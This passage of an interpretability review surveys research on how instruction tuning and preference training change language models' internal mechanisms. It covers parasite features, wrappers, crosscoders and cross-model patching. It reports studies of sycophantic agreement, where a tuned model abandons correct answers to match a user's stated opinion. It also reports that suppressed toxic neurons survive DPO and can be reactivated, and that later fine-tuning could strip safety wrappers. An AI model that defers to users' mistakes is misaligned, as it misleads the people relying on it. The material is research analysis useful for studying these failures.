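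Testing on new vocabulary doesn't expose a parasite either. In another experiment, a map used the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. It worked on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, making the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other. The maps for random models failed on new names because they had partly memorised the old ones. A parasite doesn't need to memorise words, because it uses two directions that the trained model already has, and these apply to new words as well as old ones.

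The paper does offer a way to recognise parasites. Its maps act on two coordinates, so one can move activations to any point on a plane and record the model's output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the prompts' activations already lie in the region that produces their own answer. For the parasites, the two groups of prompts are separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changes along the other. The weak point is the definition, which requires the two directions to be "causally independent". The paper acknowledges that it has no exact meaning for this term in a neural network, and gives only conditions that should usually be enough for it.

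### Several explanations at once

More than one explanation may fit even without a misleading direction. Méloux, Portet and colleagues exhaustively searched tiny networks and found many perfect circuits, and they could match the same networks with more than one algorithm. More data would not help choose between these explanations, because they already fit every possible input.

How much this matters depends on how the explanations are related. The two algorithms that fit the equality network don't conflict, since one just leaves out a step of the other. Conflicting explanations of which layers perform the computation are more troubling, because someone who wants to repair or monitor the model has to choose between them. Researchers can still look for an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, as Wu and colleagues did with the four price programs. But even finding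 that only one alignment between an algorithm and a network exists wouldn't be enough, because, as *Parasite Features* points out, that alignment could still be parasitic.

### Choosing a control

These results make an IIA score hard to interpret without a baseline. The random-weights baseline that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposed is as useful here as it is for probes. Because random Pythia models reached 100 percent, the same score on a trained model with the same kind of map is little evidence that the map reveals the model's own mechanism. It is better to use several random models and check that the trained model's score lies clearly outside their range.

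However, a random-weights control would probably miss a parasite, because parasites depend on directions for things like gender and verb number, and a model has to learn the ones that control its output. A better control keeps the trained model but tests an algorithm it can't plausibly follow, such as the rule about gender or a carry worth 7. Hewitt and Liang used random word tags as the same kind of control for probes. If the search finds the implausible variable about as easily as the plausible one, the map is too flexible to show whether the model uses the plausible one.

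An average score can also hide which inputs an explanation applies to. The grouping method from *Bucketing the Good Apples* can reveal them. Suppose swaps between price prompts nearly always worked when the price and the bound had different first digits, but often failed when those digits were the same. The average might be 0.86, but the right conclusion would be that the model compares whole dollars reliably and does something else with the cents. This would be more useful than the average and would suggest what to test next. Grouping can't detect a parasite, though, since a parasite may work equally well on all inputs.

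### What the Alpaca study had checked

By these standards, the 2023 Alpaca study was careful for its time. It anticipated some of the later advice, but it did not include the checks that would detect an intervention working through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

| Check | What it guards against | Done for Alpaca? |
|---|---|---|
| New values and wordings | Memorised training examples | Yes |
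| Rival algorithms | A score that many programs would get | Yes, four programs |
| The same search on random weights | A map that creates the behaviour | Only in the first layer, at reviewers' request |
| An absurd algorithm on the trained model | Parasite features | No |
| Deleting the subspace | A variable the model doesn't need | No |
| Tracing which heads write and read it | A route the model doesn't normally use | No |
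| Grouping inputs by successful swaps | An average that hides exceptions | Only a split into right and wrong answers |

The study's intervention worked on new bounds, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but it could still have worked through a mechanism that Alpaca does not normally use. That would require one direction in Alpaca's activations that separates prices above the lower bound from prices below it, and another that pushes the answer towards "Yes". The second kind certainly exists in a model that answers such questions. So even then, the result suggests that Alpaca's activations contain the comparison by layer 10, though Alpaca may not use it there.

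The rotation makes this reading less likely, because it limits how much of one difference a swap can turn into another. But the limit is proportional to the total difference between two activations, and the subspaces in Alpaca had hundreds of dimensions to draw on. The most direct test would be a control that uses Boundless DAS to search for an absurd variable, such as one that makes Alpaca say "Yes" when the price ends in an even digit, with the same number of dimensions and the same training. A score near 0.9 would cast serious doubt on the original finding, and a score near chance would be stronger evidence for it than any test in the paper.

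## What instruction tuning changes inside a model

Instruction tuning is brief compared with pretraining, and for Alpaca it took three hours. So short a run is unlikely to create many new mechanisms, and since 2023 most researchers who have studied the internals of tuned models have concluded that tuning mainly strengthens or redirects mechanisms the pretrained model already has. Whether they are right matters because many of the best-studied circuits come from pretrained models such as GPT-2 Small, while most people use chat models. The Alpaca study, for example, did not test whether the pretrained LLaMA already compared prices in the same way.

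Researchers can compare an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version component by component, because tuning starts from the pretrained weights and keeps the architecture. For example, attention head 7 in layer 12 of the tuned model is an altered copy of the same head in the pretrained one. They can test that head in both models, or move its output from one into the other.

### Which words change

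The cheapest comparison uses only outputs. The tuned model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. At each position $t$, a researcher gives the pretrained model the same prompt and the answer so far, and records how highly it ranks the token that the tuned model chose:

$$r_t=\text{rank of } y_t \text{ under } p_{\text{pre}}(\,\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If $r_t$ is 1, the pretrained model would have picked the same token as the tuned model. *URIAL*, by Lin and others, made this comparison for Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. The models agreed at most positions, and most of the differences were in stylistic tokens such as transitional words. Lin and others conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an AI assistant, and that most of the useful knowledge comes from pretraining.

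However, counting tokens can understate how much tuning changes a model's behavior. Suppose Llama 2 Chat refuses a request in 60 tokens where the pretrained model would have complied. Their predictions may differ on only the first three tokens, because once a response begins "I cannot", both models will most likely continue with a refusal. Only 5 percent of the tokens would then count as changed.

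Better evidence comes from attempts to get the same behaviour with less training. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes models that learned to follow instructions from responses alone, with no instructions in the training data. Training on one narrow kind of task also worked. A model tuned on poetry could respond to a request for a recipe with a recipe. The paper also describes combining an untuned model with a few handwritten rules that gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repetition and adjust the probabilities of 15 words. The rules are the strongest evidence because they change only the output probabilities, so whatever connects a request with a suitable answer must already be in the pretrained model's weights. But the answers from these methods were not especially good, so ordinary instruction tuning may still add something.

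Two other studies looked at what models know. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, found that instruction tuning mostly matches instructions with knowledge the model already has. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 123,000 examples and tested it on MMLU, the exam questions that Lieberum and colleagues had used with Chinchilla. It scored 65.8 percent both before and after tuning, and 66.0 percent when tuned on instructions that all had missing, shuffled, replaced, added or misspelled words. However, each test prompt included five worked examples, so the pretrained model hardly needed to follow an instruction.

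### LLaMA and Vicuna

Xuansheng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, were among the first to compare the internals of a chat-style model with those of its pretrained original. (This is not the Wu group behind the Alpaca study.) They used LLaMA and Vicuna, and repeated some of the work with Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version.

They began with how much each word of the prompt affects each word of the answer. The importance of prompt token $n$ to answer token $m$ is the probability that the answer token would lose if the prompt token were missing:

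$$I_{n,m}=p(y_m\mid Z_m)-p(y_m\mid Z_{m,/n})$$

Here $Z_m$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, and $Z_{m,/n}$ is the same text without token $n$. They estimated the scores from gradients, rescaled them for each answer token so that the largest was 10, and set the small ones to zero. The "density" of a prompt token is the sum of its scores divided by their 4-norm, which is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. A token that scores 10 for one answer token and 0 for the others has a density of 1. If it scores 10 for four answer tokens and 0 for the others, its density is 40/14.1, or 2.8. A high density therefore means that the prompt token influences many tokens of the answer.

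On 300 test prompts from the LIMA dataset, the instruction words had an average density of 1.56 in Vicuna and 1.27 in LLaMA. The other two sets of prompts gave smaller gaps in the same direction. The measure may largely reflect whether the answer is on topic, rather than how the model processes instructions, because each model's score comes from its own answers and Vicuna follows instructions more often. When Vicuna failed to follow a LIMA instruction, its density was only 1.28, almost the same as LLaMA's average.

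Xuansheng Wu and colleagues also examined the weights. For each attention head, they listed the pairs of words that its query and key weights connect most strongly. Among the heads whose number of pairs for a given verb changed after instruction tuning, they counted how many gained pairs. In the first eight layers, 66 percent gained pairs for instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify", compared with 50 percent for ordinary verbs. In the next eight layers, the figures were 62 and 51 percent, a difference that could be chance. The difference had disappeared or reversed by the last sixteen layers. In Mistral, too, the difference was clear only in the first eight layers.

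The MLP layers changed very little by the study's measure. The study found the main directions in each layer's output weights, had ChatGPT describe the words closest to each, and sorted the descriptions by use. The share relevant to writing rose from 51.5 to 53.5 percent and the share relevant to coding from 28.6 to 29.5, while translation fell from 26.3 to 25.3. The balance between grammar, word structure and meaning stayed the same. These results depend on ChatGPT's labels. The study also didn't intervene on heads or MLP layers, so it can't establish that any of these changes makes Vicuna follow instructions.

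*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared the attention of language models, including Alpaca, with people's eye movements during reading. Larger models' attention resembled the eye movements more closely, but instruction tuning did not increase the resemblance. It did make attention more sensitive to an instruction in the prompt.

### A wrapper around an old ability

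Nobody has a full list of what LLaMA could do before tuning, which makes it hard to tell whether an ability is new. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial tasks, so they knew what each model had learned.

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model pretrained to count letters in a string, mostly *a*, and fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. On a string with four *a*'s and nine *b*'s, this shortcut gives five instead of nine. Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining did well only on strings where the shortcut worked.

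Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count *a*'s and lowered its performance on the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. Fine-tuning had left the old ability in place and added a small change that altered how the model used the result.

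They also trained the models to count *a* again. A model that had switched to counting *b* relearned this perfectly in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had learned only *b* in pretraining. If pretraining had included plenty of both letters, relearning took 100 to 1,000 steps.

A more realistic test used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a control whose pretraining data contained no twists. It gives the percentage of stories that a version of GPT-3.5 classified as having a twist.

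| Training steps | Model tuned to avoid twists | Model pretrained without twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 |

Both models start at 12 percent, but the first recovers much faster, presumably because it still has most of what it needs. This matters for safety training too, because later fine-tuning on something apparently unrelated could accidentally remove a wrapper.

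The popular wrapper account has limits. Jain and colleagues built the shortcut into the data and fine-tuned at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than the pretraining average. At the higher of these rates, with no shortcut available, one model changed which letter it attended to. The wrapper result therefore applies to fine-tuning at low learning rates on a task close to something the model can already do. Alpaca's training fits that description fairly well, but longer training may not.

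### The same circuit in LLaMA and its descendants

In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and others published a study of entity tracking, which Jain and colleagues cite as support. In the task, a model is told which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. Prakash and others found a circuit for this in LLaMA 7B and tested the same heads in Vicuna and in two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. The circuit worked in all of them, and in each model it found the answer by tracking the position of the right object in the list.

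Knowing that the models share a circuit doesn't explain why some of them do better. To find out, Prakash and others used cross-model patching, which inserts an activation from one model into the other on the same input $x$, as *Weight Patching* did later:

$$a^{l,h}_{\text{pre}}(x)\;\leftarrow\;a^{l,h}_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

If patching an attention head's output from the tuned model into the pretrained model improves the pretrained model's answers, the effect of tuning is present at that head, though its cause may lie in earlier layers. Patching in heads that carry information about the object's position accounted for most of the improvement. Tuning had improved an existing step without adding a new one. But the large gains were in the models trained on arithmetic, so this is better evidence about fine-tuning in general than about instruction tuning.

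*The Rephrase Circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied cross-model patching to the realistic instruction to rephrase a sentence. If the sentence contains "quick", a good rephrasing should use another word. Tuning changed how strongly two existing heads in the same layer attend to "quick". One head lowers the logit of words it attends to, and its attention weight on "quick" rose from 0.37 to 0.85. The other promotes "quick" and its synonyms, and its attention weight on the word fell from 0.17 to 0.03. The post describes the weaker promotion of synonyms as a drawback, since a rephrasing needs them, so the second change may not have helped.

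### Toxic text and preference training

The studies of Vicuna and of counting letters all concern supervised training on example answers. Training on preferences could work differently, since it also penalises text the model would otherwise write. Andrew Lee and others examined this in 2024 by training GPT-2 Medium to produce less toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better of two continuations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

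They first looked for the source of the toxic text. An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$m(x)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i^\top x)\,v_i$$

where $k_i$ determines which activations $x$ switch neuron $i$ on, and $v_i$ is the vector it then adds to the residual stream. Some of the $v_i$ promote insults and obscenities. One might expect DPO to erase them, but Lee and others found that they were still there after training, almost unchanged. Many small changes elsewhere in the model had instead shifted the activations away from the region where these neurons switch on. If $k_i^\top x$ was 2 before training and the shift lowers it by 2.5, the neuron contributes almost nothing, even though its own weights are the same.

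To test this explanation, they scaled up the $k_i$ vectors of a few toxic neurons so that the neurons switched on more easily, and the toxic text returned. Because the intervention tested a specific prediction, this is one of the more convincing results on either kind of training. However, it covers only one behaviour in a small model that had not been instruction-tuned.

### Similar activations on web text, different ones on instructions

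Patching needs a task. A broader comparison asks whether two models arrange many texts in the same way. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, recorded activations at the last token of 2,048 web texts. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar activations at a given layer. The similarity between two layers $f$ and $g$ is the average share of these neighbours that they have in common:

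$$\text{similarity}(f,g)=\frac{1}{10\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big|N_f(x)\cap N_g(x)\big|$$

$D$ is the set of texts and $N_f(x)$ is the set of neighbours of text $x$ at layer $f$. If two layers agree on seven of the ten neighbours of a text, that text contributes 0.7. Rotating the activation space does not change the measure, so it also works for models with different architectures. Wolfram and Schein used it mainly to compare 24 models from several companies, and found that layers at similar relative depths resemble one another.

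An appendix to the paper compares Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version. Every layer closely resembled its counterpart on web text, but the late layers were much less similar on prompts from an instruction-following benchmark. Tuning therefore seems to have left the processing of ordinary text mostly unchanged and altered late processing when the prompt contains an instruction.

This is consistent with a wrapper but doesn't establish one. Late layers at the last token largely represent the next word. The two versions of Gemma would often begin their replies to an instruction with different words, which alone would make their late activations differ. The measure doesn't show whether the difference comes from an altered mechanism in the late layers or a small change earlier in the model.

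### Features learned on both models

Similarity scores don't name what changed. Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in October 2024, are an attempt to do so. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Both models process the same text, and a single list of features has to reconstruct both activations:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W^{A}h^{A}+W^{B}h^{B}+b\big),\qquad \hat h^{A}=b^A+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{A},\qquad \hat h^{B}=b^B+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{B}$$

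Here $A$ is the pretrained model and $B$ the tuned one. Each feature has one strength $f_i$ but a separate direction for each model. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on the lengths of the directions:

$$L=\lVert h^A-\hat h^A\rVert^2+\lVert h^B-\hat h^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)$$

After training, a researcher compares the lengths of $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. If they are about equal, both models have the feature. If $d_i^A$ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model, which is what researchers looking for new mechanisms hope to find.

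The penalty can create false examples of such features. Suppose a feature is present in both models, with strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the pretrained one, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. If the crosscoder reconstructs the feature in the pretrained model with strength $z$, this adds $(0.2-z)^2+0.4z$ to the loss, which is smallest at $z=0$. For the tuned model, the corresponding term is $(1-z)^2+0.4z$, which is smallest at $z=0.8$. The crosscoder therefore drops the feature from the pretrained model and keeps it in the tuned one, so the feature appears to be new even though tuning only made it five times as strong.

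Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and others reported in 2025 that many features that had seemed specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were also in the pretrained model. With a different way of enforcing sparsity, they still found some features specific to the chat model, including features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. This is some of the better evidence that tuning adds new representations. It is weaker evidence of new mechanisms, since a refusal feature could be a new combination of things the pretrained model already computed.

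### Heads that carry a user's opinion

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026) has the most detailed comparison of individual heads. Chen, Ying and colleagues studied why Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives up a correct answer when a user prefers a wrong one. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly, but gets wrong after the user adds something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

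They patched the last token's residual stream from the plain prompt into the prompt with the opinion, one layer at a time. Patching began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. As a comparison, they swapped the letters of two options with no opinion stated, which also changes the correct letter. Patching from the plain prompt then had no effect until layer 17. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

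Patching attention heads one at a time showed that a few heads in layers 0 to 16 matter only when the prompt contains an opinion. Heads in later layers matter with or without an opinion, and seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Patching just the four early heads with the strongest effect lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 percent.

Chen and colleagues then ran the same analysis on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. This model has no chat template, and "I" and "you" have no fixed meaning for it, so they replaced the opinion with the sentence "The answer is (B)." They also gave the tuned model this sentence, inside its chat template. The effects below are normalised logit differences, where 1 means a patch fully restores the original answer.

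| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the models, across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects on pretrained effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average of the ten strongest, pretrained | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average of the ten strongest, tuned | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Answer retrieval is practically the same in the base and instruction-tuned models. Most of the heads that carry the user's opinion already exist before tuning, but their effect more than doubles after it. If this is right, training a model to be helpful amplified a mechanism that makes it agree with users' mistakes.

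The size of the increase is less certain. The 0.116 and 0.051 are averages over the heads that were strongest in the tuned model, which favours the tuned model, and the slope across all early heads suggests a smaller increase of about a third. The chat template could also explain some of the increase, since only the tuned model had one. The pretrained model's prompt contains "The answer is (B)." shortly before "The answer is (", so simple copying may explain part of its result. Chen and colleagues showed that the strongest opinion heads in the tuned model are not typical copying heads, but they did not report the same check for the pretrained model.

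### A case for changed processing

The best evidence against the view that tuning only adjusts strengths comes from an experiment on repeated words. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had 15 models classify a series of nouns as living or nonliving. Each target word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between repetitions. They measured how much the log-probability of the right label, minus that of the wrong one, rose from the first appearance to the fourth.

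Repetition helped all seven pretrained models a lot, by 5.0 to 6.9, and the number of words in between made no difference. It helped the eight tuned models less, and in most of them the benefit faded as the gap grew. It made two of them worse, including the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

Ren and Wang then removed the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted the benefit:

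| Model | Benefit of repetition | After removing ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 6.89 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 5.52 | 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | 2.31 | 2.14 |

Removing random heads from the pretrained models had little effect. Ren and Wang interpret the results as a shift from automatic to controlled processing, a distinction psychologists make in people. In the table, each pretrained model without the ten heads benefits about as much as its tuned version does, so tuning may simply have weakened the route through those heads.

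That explanation is incomplete. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with dots, repetition still helped the pretrained models slightly, by 0.70 on average, but hurt the tuned ones by 2.36. Weakening a helpful mechanism can remove the benefit of repetition, but it can't make repetition harmful. Something in the tuned models works against the right label when the word has appeared before without an answer. It could be a new mechanism, or an old tendency to avoid repetition that tuning strengthened. Ren and Wang did not identify the components responsible. The tuned models' prompts also used chat templates, so a row of dots may have been a stranger input for them than for the pretrained models.

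### Carrying findings over to chat models

How far these results generalise depends on the training that separates the two models, which differs from study to study.

| Comparison | Training between the two models | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xuansheng Wu and colleagues | Supervised | Gradients and weights |
| Jain and colleagues | Supervised, on small models | Removing neurons, retraining |
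| Prakash and others | Supervised | Patching within and between models |
| Lee and others | Preference pairs (DPO) | Scaling neurons' input weights |
| *URIAL* | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Outputs |
| Wolfram and Schein | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Similarity of activations |
| Chen and colleagues | Supervised, then preference pairs | Patching heads |
| Ren and Wang | Varies by model | Removing heads |

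The evidence that tuning keeps a model's existing mechanisms and changes their strengths is good for supervised tuning and fair for training on preference pairs. For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from the two comparisons in the table that include no interventions. Ren and Wang point out that separating the effects of supervised tuning from those of preference training would require saved copies of one model from successive training stages. Developers now also use much longer reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, and none of these comparisons isolates its effects. The wrapper result came from deliberately small updates, so there is little reason to assume that it holds for this longer training.

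A circuit found in a pretrained model is a good guide to where to look in its chat version, if the tuning was ordinary. The circuit's locations are likely to carry over better than its effect sizes. The heads that retrieve a multiple-choice answer in Llama 3.1 barely changed during tuning, so it is more plausible that the "correct letter" heads in the pretrained Chinchilla would also have survived it. It is riskier to assume this of heads that respond to what the user wants, and researchers should measure those again in the tuned model.

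A researcher can also separate the effect of the weights from that of the chat template by running both models on the same plain text, then running the tuned model again with its template. If a head's effect changes only in the last run, the template is responsible. Running both models on the price task could likewise settle whether Alpaca's comparisons came from LLaMA. The rotation learned on Alpaca fits LLaMA's activations, so a researcher could apply it unchanged after adding a few solved examples to the prompt to get LLaMA to attempt the task.

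Negative findings are less safe to generalize than positive ones, whether from a pretrained model to its chat version or the reverse, because a model can contain mechanisms that a test of its outputs would miss. For example, a pretrained model that never refuses may still contain most of what refusal requires, and a chat model that never writes insults may still have the neurons that produce them.
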